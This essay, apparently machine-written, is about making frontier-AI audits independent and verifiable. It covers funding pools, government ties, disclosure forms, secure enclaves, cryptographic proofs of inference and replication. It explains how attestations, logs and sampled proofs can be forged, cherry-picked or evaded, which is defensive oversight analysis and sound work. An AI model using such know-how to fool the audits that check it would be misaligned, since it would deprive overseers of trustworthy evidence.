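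In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose more financial rules than AEF-1 does, but their rules on owning shares are more lenient. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company, but other team members could if they disclosed them. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to observe a cooling-off period, and a public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Because experts are scarce, someone who had recently left a developer could still work on an audit in a narrow technical role.

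Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and they concede that AI may need a higher one. A firm with clients of equal size would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Irregular would probably fail this test. It earned most of its 2025 revenue from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least one of them must have supplied more than a sixth of the total.

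Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress on better ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. But that November, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies were still choosing and paying for their own evaluations. They use "independent verification organisation" to mean a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria.

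The proposed remedy resembles Gujarat's. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and an administrator controlled by neither the developers nor the evaluators would choose among competing bids. The evaluator would be paid at agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It could not sell the developer advice on fixing what it found. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a friendlier one. Part of the pool would pay for replications, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto.

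Two of the authors run a project that provides testing infrastructure, so they could gain from a bigger market for evaluation. But the Gujarat experiment, in which they had no part, supports their main idea.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar pooled fund, modeled on Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that began with steam boilers. TÜV has a good reputation for independence from the businesses it inspects. But one of TÜV Rheinland's joint ventures was among the laboratories that the FCC removed over ties to the Chinese state, so protecting an inspector from its customers does not ensure its independence from governments.

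### Independent of whom

The American laws have the same gap. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Law or bill | Status | What it asks of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | "Competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026; developers need not use an approved evaluator | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
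| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025; voluntary licence | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods |

A laboratory owned by a foreign ministry could be financially independent of every AI company, perhaps more easily than a private firm could, since it wouldn't need their fees. It is reasonable for Illinois to leave counter-intelligence to the federal government, but readers who see "independent auditor" on a report should know that the law means financial independence from AI companies.

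The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception could be a problem because a developer that rejected foreign candidates on security grounds might soon be able to say it had found nobody suitable. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means in practice, so the AI Office's support for AEF-1 is useful.

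Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", but they include government entities among the possible auditors, and their rules for individual auditors nearly all concern money and jobs in the industry. Their only detailed safeguard against government influence applies to the body that would set standards and oversee the auditors. That body would have several sources of funding, and several governments would endorse its standards and could appoint and remove board members.

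This would make it harder for one government to bend the rules. It would help less if the governments on the board were close allies, and it is hard to imagine the United States and China both agreeing to take part. It also wouldn't stop a government from pressuring an auditor directly.

Adan and colleagues' definition of independence comes closer to covering governments. They call an evaluation independent only if the evaluator is free from undue influence by the developer and by whoever supplies the computers, data, money and model access. Those suppliers would include a ministry that pays for an evaluator's computers. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control these resources were never more than partly independent.

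Adan and colleagues treat a resource as the evaluator's own if the provider can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. This test is useful for judging government funding. A three-year grant that ministers can't cancel leaves an evaluator freer than a contract they renew every year, even if the sums are equal. But a self-funded evaluator with its own computers must still obey a court order, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture legal protections for auditors.

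### Four levels of control over the auditor

Most of these proposals treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead grades independence from 0 to 3. The scheme is designed for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, but its levels of control would suit other AI audits too.

An audit gets separate grades for who controls the auditor, how little technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and how hard it would be to alter or fake the evidence. Shared technology matters because two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

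The levels for control are as follows. The percentages are Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions, which they did not measure.

| Level | Who controls the auditor | Assumed chance of reporting a fault it has caught | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent or its operators | 0% | An agent's report on its own work |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team | 60% | A developer's internal testers |
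| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | 90% | Irregular |
| 3 | Someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | 100% | Gujarat's auditors under the new system |

Ghanem and Al-Bander place a government-appointed auditor with a legal right of access, such as a regulator, at level 3. That rating fairly reflects the auditor's distance from the audited company, but it is the same whether the ministry that appointed the auditor wants to export the model or has no stake in it. The scheme also assumes that the parties don't secretly collude.

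Who appoints an outside firm matters a good deal in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model. A firm that uses different technology from the audited system and has well-protected records catches 85.9% of the hardest faults that the system itself missed. The firm reports all of those faults if a regulator appointed it, but only nine-tenths of them, or 77.3%, if the audited company hired it.

If the government withheld one awkward finding in ten, level 3 would lose its advantage, because 90% of 85.9% is 77.3% again. If it withheld four in ten, the figure would fall to about 52%, no better than a company's internal team using the same technology. Appointment by a government improves an audit only if the government is less likely than a paid contractor to withhold bad findings. The reported pause in CAISI's publications is a reason not to assume this, although the findings presumably still reached officials.

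Existing institutes don't fit the levels neatly. No developer appoints or pays UK AISI, so it belongs at the top level for financial independence. But it had no power to make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1, and no level describes an auditor that is financially independent but needs the developer's consent to get access.

Ghanem and Al-Bander don't think a regulator's appointment is enough on its own. An auditor chosen by a regulator would get an overall grade of 1 if it had to rely on logs the AI provider could rewrite, and in their model it would miss two of the four types of fault entirely.

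In their procedure, the auditor first maps who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, and only then grades control. Outsiders can check the map against contracts and payment records. It could easily include government ministries, but it would also need to show who can compel each party by law.

### Why a government tie is harder to manage than a shareholding

Kalkar and colleagues write that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are "harder to identify and contain". They leave the remedy to future research.

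If an evaluator owns shares in OpenAI, a broker has a record of them, their value is known, and the evaluator can sell them or sit out one evaluation. Recusal doesn't work for conflicts that come from jurisdiction, though, because if everyone subject to American law had to stay away from American models, hardly any of the evaluators who now get early access would be left. A cooling-off period doesn't help either, because a country's power over a firm based there doesn't fade after two years. And a public register can't include a secret order that the law forbids the firm to mention.

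The gap is narrower than Kalkar and colleagues suggest, because many government ties consist of money and jobs. A limit on income from one client could apply to a ministry as well as to a developer. A cooling-off period could cover people who move between CAISI and a private evaluator. Someone with a current duty to an intelligence unit could stay off the most sensitive tests, as a shareholder would. The Pentagon's remedies for foreign-owned contractors show that even ownership can be manageable when the regulator has jurisdiction over the company. These measures would not resolve cases where the regulator lacks jurisdiction or a government's control is secret.

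Ideology can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that many evaluators share friends, careers and "similar schools of thought" with the staff of frontier companies. Requiring evaluators to register their beliefs would be intrusive, and they could easily lie. Kalkar and colleagues ask evaluators to make their value judgements explicit and to keep a record linking each finding to its evidence. That seems right, and so does having people with different views test the same model.

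### A one-page disclosure form

Some evaluators already publish some of the information readers need. METR says that it is funded by donations, that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and that it works with American, British and EU government bodies. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

The people who write the rules have ties as well. The Decoder reported that AVERI, the institute Brundage leads, had raised $7.5 million from funders including the AI Underwriting Company. Two people from that company helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. An insurer benefits when someone else checks the risks it covers. That is a legitimate reason to want audits, but it is also an interest that should be disclosed. AVERI also endorsed the bill that became Illinois's audit law, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and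 Governance* (2026).

A standard form would make such facts easy to find and compare. The one below draws on the proposals above and shows answers from Larkmoor, a fictional 40-employee British firm that tests models for hacking ability.

| Question | Larkmoor's answer | What a reader still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns 5% or more, and who controls the votes? | Two founders with 62%; a venture fund with 30% | Who put money into the fund, or whether a founder holds shares for someone else |
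| Which legal entities do the work, and where are their staff? | London, 31 people; Virginia, 9 people | Whether a foreign government can put pressure on an employee's family |
| Where did last year's income come from? | One AI developer 48%; British government 14%; US government 5%; others 33% | Government money that arrives through a private contractor |
| Do staff on this test have recent or current ties to an intelligence, military or police body? | Two former intelligence employees; one person with a current reserve duty, kept off unreleased models | Informal contacts, and service that the law forbids someone to reveal |
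| Which laws could force the firm to hand over material or keep quiet? | British and American law; either may forbid the firm to disclose an order | Whether anyone has used them |
| Who chose and paid the firm for this test? | The developer, which paid a fixed fee | Hopes of another contract |
| Who can edit, delay or block the report? | The developer can remove security details; it removed three passages | What the passages contained, and whether they mattered |

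The most important answer is that Larkmoor gets 48% of its revenue from its biggest customer. The firm has far more to fear from losing that customer than from anything in its answer about staff, which a reader worried about British intelligence might check first. The British government's 14% share of revenue would be within a 15% limit but over a 10% one.

The form could still understate government funding. Suppose that a defence company spending a British ministry's money provides 15% of Larkmoor's income, almost half of the amount listed under "others". The government then pays for 29% of Larkmoor's work, twice what the form shows, even if Larkmoor answered honestly. The question should therefore also cover any government money that the firm knows it receives through a contractor.

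The disclosure form is weakest against secret control. Crypto AG, for example, could have answered the ownership question with the name of its Munich board member. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a state secretly controls Larkmoor. If an independent firm always returns a clean form, and a controlled firm lies and is caught only one time in ten, a clean form lowers the estimate only from 5% to about 4.5%.

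A firm could add a dated statement that it has received no secret order, and remove the statement if it ever receives one. Some American technology companies have tried this. However, a court might treat the removal as an illegal disclosure, and a firm that receives an order might leave the statement in.

Someone has to check the evaluators' answers. The body that licenses evaluators could compare their income figures with their accounts and suspend a firm that lied, as the FCC does with laboratories. Readers should trust a firm less if it refuses to answer without a good reason. But they have to accept "the law does not allow an answer" as a reply, or an honest firm that is barred from answering will look worse than one that lies.

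Government institutes should fill in the form too. CAISI would have to name the Commerce Department as its owner and list the officials who can hold back a report. Most readers would find that list more useful than another paragraph on method.

Readers also need to know about the test itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a list from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers the method, the version tested and the sources of error. It also allows evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. That is sensible, but the evaluator should mark each omission and name whoever decided on it, because a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing result would also cite "security".

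### Asking about military service

The question about whether staff have done military service is the one most likely to do harm. In a country with conscription, it mainly reveals who hasn't served. They may have been exempt because of illness or religion, and in Israel, where most Arab citizens don't serve, the answer can reveal someone's ethnicity. The answers are also nearly useless as evidence of state control over a firm, because most of its staff would have served either way.

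A better question is whether anyone working on the test has a current obligation to an intelligence, military or police body, or has held a professional post in one in the past five years. A former conscript who drove a lorry at 19 can answer no. A five-year limit would probably also leave out Nevo's 12 years in Unit 8200, so founders and directors should disclose their whole careers, since they control the firm and many of them already tell reporters about their service.

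For other employees, the public form should give numbers instead of names. In a small office, people could still be identified from the numbers. If Larkmoor reported that one of its nine staff in Virginia used to work for the NSA, colleagues could probably guess who it was, so Larkmoor should publish a figure for the whole firm. Firms could give the names to the licensing body in confidence.

Secrecy law also limits what evaluators can disclose. Former members of Britain's intelligence agencies have a lifelong duty of secrecy about their work, so they may need permission to reveal more than the name of their old employer.

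Firms must not use the disclosure question to screen out job applicants. US law forbids employers to reject someone for having served in the US armed forces, though it doesn't protect veterans of foreign armies in the same way. British law forbids discrimination by nationality. A firm that stopped hiring Israelis or Chinese citizens to avoid having ties to disclose could break the law. It would also lose good testers, since some people learn to break into computers in intelligence units.

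A disclosed tie should restrict an evaluator's work only as far as the concern requires. Someone with a current duty to an intelligence service could be kept off unreleased models but still build tests for public ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited technical role for people who have just left a developer, which would also work here. The disclosure form should be the same in every country, because if only Chinese or Israeli firms were asked a question, readers would learn more about the form's writer than about the firms.

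### Government evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that arguments over what the evaluators could publish had begun by October. Working inside the company gives evaluators better access, but the developer still chooses them.

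Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In November, he outlined legislation in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

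Members of Congress have proposed two ways of organising AI testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies, Transformer reported in December. Other bills, two of which Kalkar and colleagues describe, would use federally licensed private evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would have evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department assess the largest developers every six months. The draft Great American AI Act would make CAISI the main licensing body and bar lawsuits against evaluators except for wilful misconduct.

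The case for government evaluators is strong because a developer couldn't drop them after a bad result, and they wouldn't have to ask for access a few weeks before a launch. But they would depend on the department that hires them, sets their budget and decides what they may publish. The SAFE AI Act would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad.

If the developer pays a licensed private evaluator and the department can revoke its licence, the evaluator has a reason to please both. The pool that Kalkar and colleagues propose would remove the dependence on the developer. But they would house the pool within the body that licenses evaluators, and the American bills give licensing to government agencies. Under those bills, the proposal could leave a government agency choosing the evaluators and receiving every full report, including the confidential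 parts.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that the licensing body need not be part of the government. As safeguards, they would bar it from carrying out evaluations, govern the pool separately, and keep the findings from the administrator who pays the evaluators. They also want findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", so that an official, rather than the evaluator who finds a danger, decides whether to block the model.

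Anthropic's draft bill, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, would let officials act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this lets a developer set the agenda and ignores more common harms. They have a point, but a high threshold also makes it harder for a hostile administration to block a model out of spite, which Anthropic has reason to worry about.

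Most of these limits restrict what a government can do to a company and would do little to stop the government from hiding a finding. To prevent that, the law could require a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 30 days, unless a named official signs and dates a reason for delay. A congressional committee could receive the full report either way.

Keeping a private evaluator alongside the government's would help too, especially if the two had opposite reasons to misreport. Suppose each is right 90% of the time when honest and has a 30% chance of capture, independently of the other. A captured private evaluator always says "safe", to please the developer. If a captured government evaluator always says "unsafe", to justify tighter controls, two "safe" reports are about 23 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If it always says "safe" instead, because the government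 wants to sell the model abroad, the ratio is only about 6. This is a good reason to put government evaluators in a department that does not promote exports.

Transformer reported that neither the SAFE AI Act nor the main competing proposals would override stronger state laws. Illinois's private audits could therefore continue alongside the federal ones and provide a partial second opinion.

None of this would do much to reassure readers in Delhi or Brussels, who would see American officials vouching for American products. Their governments might ask to put their own evaluators inside the same companies. The US government would probably refuse for fear of leaks, and they would have the same reason to refuse if American officials asked to work inside an Indian or European developer.

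## Technical checks that reduce the need to trust the evaluator

A government that won't admit foreign evaluators to its AI companies might still let them send in test questions if neither side could see the other's secrets. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement on tests of this kind with OpenMined, an American non-profit that makes software for working with confidential data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. The findings should inform voluntary standards. The announcement contains no results, and NIST had listed none among CAISI's updates by early June.

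### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined has published more about its own pilots, which use secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep their contents encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read them. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Neither organisation risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

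The first pilots with real confidential data took place in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. AVERI, Brundage's institute, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

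Google wants double-blind evaluations partly to make its scores more believable. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the questions to a student who has peeked at an exam. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilots, cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of 31 models.

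The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety. Its first author, Andrew Trask, works for both Google and OpenMined, which Google has funded. An outside review of the security claims would therefore be useful before CAISI builds on them.

### How an attested evaluation works

Inspectors use hashes to compare software builds. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so if someone publishes a file's hash and later swaps the file, others can detect the change by hashing the new one.

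A hash hides a long file well, but the contents of a short one can be guessed. If an evaluator published the hash of the word "safe", anyone could hash the likely verdicts and find the match. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

The second ingredient is a key that the chipmaker builds into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement of which software it has loaded. Because the key never leaves the chip, only the chip can produce the signature, which anyone can check against a certificate from the chipmaker.

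Suppose Larkmoor, the fictional British testing firm, evaluates a closed American model. A procedure that combines the ones in *Double Blind Evals* and in Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, would run as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. Larkmoor publishes a hash of its questions, scoring code and analysis plan.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts an enclave, using software that both have read. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret.
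3. The chip signs an attestation that lists the hashes of the software and includes the enclave's public key. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one.
4. The developer encrypts the weights, and Larkmoor encrypts its questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
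5. The enclave hashes what it has received, runs the test, and releases the score with a signed record of all the hashes.
6. The enclave shuts down and its keys disappear. Larkmoor puts the record in a public log.

An outsider can now check the signature and compare the hashes in the record with those published in step 1. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the stated test gave the stated score on the stated model, and the outsider doesn't have to rely on Larkmoor's word. Schnabl and colleagues add a stage for customers, in which the developer also serves the model from an enclave and each answer comes with a record tying it to the tested weights. Customers of a closed model could then check that they were using the version Larkmoor tested.

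### Where the August pilots still relied on Google

An attestation only identifies a program, so a program that secretly copied Larkmoor's questions to the developer would also get a genuine attestation. Both sides therefore need to read the code beforehand. But the code that runs a commercial model is itself a trade secret. OpenMined's solution lets a developer black out passages of the code, as long as those passages can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

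Google couldn't fully meet this condition. Trask and colleagues explain that rebuilding Gemini's software from open components would have taken too much engineering, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

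So the evaluators had to trust Google on several points to keep their prompts hidden from it. They still had better protection than usual, since in an ordinary test the developer receives every prompt in plain text. A stricter pilot would use another company's cloud and have the evaluators verify the attestation themselves.

### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The enclave caused little of the delay, since the same model produced only 2.04 tokens per second on a similar processor outside an enclave. They also had to compress the model to fit, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared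 with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

Newer GPUs also have enclaves, and the August pilots used one of these GPUs, an Nvidia H100. Trask and colleagues say the enclave reduces speed by less than 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia, which sells the chip, and published no measurements of their own. They say the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

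Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors might learn too little about such models from the trusted output of one chip. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that these methods needed significant efficiency gains before they would suit frontier models. The August pilots were a real advance on GPT-2, but nobody has yet published an attested test of a top model.

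### Proofs that don't rely on a chipmaker

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without trusting the hardware that ran it. Checking the proof can take much less computation than repeating the work.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose someone claims that the grid A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the grid B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), equals the grid C, with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The last number should be 8. A checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them to get (2, 5), then multiplies A by that result to get (12, 26). Multiplying C by the same two random numbers gives (12, 28), so the claim is false.

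With grids 4,096 numbers wide, the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. A false result could pass if the second random number happened to be 0, so checkers draw the numbers from a very large range. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind. They also make the prover commit to its numbers with hashes first, so the checker doesn't need a copy of the weights.

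Whoever makes the proof bears the expense. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model but cost only 6.4 cents. Proving 12,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 38 hours and cost $94, if they could be packed into full-length proofs. Proving times have fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a much smaller model.

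A proof from Solberg's system is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. An institute that lacks the computers to run a model, as Kenya's may, could therefore check someone else's result for itself. However, the proofs don't hide the model's weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model.

Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system that hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Solberg, who built a competing system, reports that each proof covers only one token by default, and that Anthropic checked the protocol's mathematics by computer but only tested the programs. Anthropic has also promised a prototype for tying a model's outputs to specific weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which presents another rival system, estimates FlashProve's cost from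 Anthropic's figures.

| Prototype | Model | Method | Hides the weights? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Enclave without a GPU | Yes | 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU |
| Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | GPU enclave | Yes | Under 5% slower, on Nvidia's figure |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Proof | No | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
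| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Proof | Yes | 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the prompt |

Both proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary models varies from machine to machine. Solberg's version picks a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time, though it scores only 1.4 points lower on a general-knowledge test. A proof also covers only what the model wrote, so in a hacking test the reader would still have to trust whoever ran the simulated network.

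Checking random samples of the computation takes far less computing time than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover's work took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of the same model. But sampling is better at catching a company that takes shortcuts throughout the computation than one that alters a few answers. Song's default settings allow just under half of the computation to be wrong. If someone changed 10 answers out of 1,000, checking 100 at random would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and ten answers could be enough to change a close verdict.

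### Genuine records of hand-picked runs

Neither an attestation nor a proof shows how many other runs there were. Trask and colleagues mention a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and then published the best score.

The same trick would work with attested tests. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, and a developer repeats it with fresh questions until the model passes, a dangerous model would have a 94% chance of passing within 27 runs. A safe model would almost certainly pass too, so a validly signed record of a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

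The remedy is to record each run before anyone knows its result. The enclave could be programmed to start only after a public log has given the run a number, and the log would then show 26 runs with no published score. This works only if the developer can't practise on the same questions outside the enclave, which is another reason to keep the questions secret.

Attestation also can't improve a badly chosen test, such as a hacking benchmark that leaves out power stations. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the phrase "well-attested irrelevance" for the result of attesting a bad audit.

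### Logs, plans and held-back questions

Some cheaper checks need no special hardware. The simplest is to publish a test's logs, so that readers can see what the model did and how the evaluator scored it. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that whoever holds an ordinary log can rewrite it. If the evaluator immediately sends a hash of each log to an outside witness, readers can detect later changes, but the evaluator could still have invented the log before sending the hash.

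A log can also be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm whose software recorded web pages but stopped reading each one at about 8 megabytes. For 74 addresses, the software had correctly hashed the data up to that limit, which may have been only the start of the page. A transcript of a hacking test cut off in the same way could miss a break-in hundreds of steps into the run. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out. Such a statement might have revealed the batch of transcripts that Anthropic's search missed in July 2026.

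If the logs contain attack methods, an evaluator can publish the hashes at once and show the full logs only to a second evaluator.

Fixing the analysis plan in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing the benchmarks or their weights after seeing the scores. NIST advises evaluators to be explicit about the statistical model they use. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, and publishing a dated hash of the plan beforehand would have let readers confirm this. The evaluator would also have to reveal every plan it hashed, because otherwise it could register ten and show only the one that gave the answer it wanted.

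An evaluator can also hold back some of its questions for someone else to use. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, and AVERI's pilot drew on a reserve that no model had processed. An outsider could check the evaluator by splitting the questions at random and giving half to a second evaluator with different ties. If the first evaluator's score is much more favorable, either it slanted the result or the developer had already seen the first evaluator's half.

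Each evaluator's share of the questions has to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and each evaluator has 200 questions, chance will often produce gaps of up to 8 percentage points. Each evaluator would need about 3,200 questions to reduce those gaps to 2 points.

### Replication with open weights

A second evaluator who repeats a test on an open-weight model may get slightly different answers, because machines round differently. This has made it hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or forgery. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. A second evaluator who knew the first one's hardware, software and settings could then expect an identical transcript. If the first evaluator had forged 5% of its transcripts, re-running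 60 chosen at random would expose at least one forgery about 95% of the time.

Replication is probably the best value of all these checks for CAISI's reports on Chinese models, since it needs no new cryptography.

| Check | Slanted findings | Suppressed findings | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested test | Prevents a false score, but not a poor choice of test | No help unless a log counts every run | Hides the model and the questions if the chip and software are sound |
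| Cryptographic proof | Same, without trusting the chipmaker | No help unless a log counts every run | Depends on the system; Solberg's reveals the weights over time |
| Published logs | Readers can check the scoring | Missing runs show if an outsider numbers them | Can make leaks worse |
| Plan fixed in advance | Stops changes made after seeing the scores | Shows that someone planned a test | No effect |
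| Held-back questions | Exposes differences larger than chance | The second evaluator can publish its half | May reveal that questions leaked |
| Replication on open weights | Exposes false scores and poor set-ups | Others can find the result for themselves | No effect on weights that are already public |

### The chipmaker and its government

The enclaves in these prototypes depend on chips or systems from Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, all American companies. If the US government obtained a chipmaker's signing keys, it could forge an attestation that outsiders couldn't distinguish from a real one, just as nobody could find the secret behind Dual EC by checking its outputs. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a reader in Beijing who distrusts CAISI still has only limited reason to trust an attestation from an American chip.

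Attestation makes cheating harder because a captured evaluator could no longer just write down a false score. It would need help from a chipmaker, which would be risking its worldwide business. This is a large improvement if the suspect is a small private firm, but a smaller one if it is the chipmaker's own government.

Physical access is a further weakness. Schnabl and colleagues expect encrypted memory to defeat an attacker in the room with the machine, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves are designed to stop hostile software and that users must judge the building's security separately. A government can send people into a data centre on its territory, so an enclave's location matters as well as its maker.

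Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can pick the attestation they trust. This makes the score harder to forge, but it also makes secret model weights or test questions more likely to leak, because one compromised enclave is enough to expose them. If each of three makers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three attestations are forged is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks rises from 5% to 14%. An open-weight model tested with public questions has no secrets to leak, so the only drawback of using several makers is the extra cost. For an unreleased model with dangerous abilities, a single enclave in a well-guarded building is probably the better choice.
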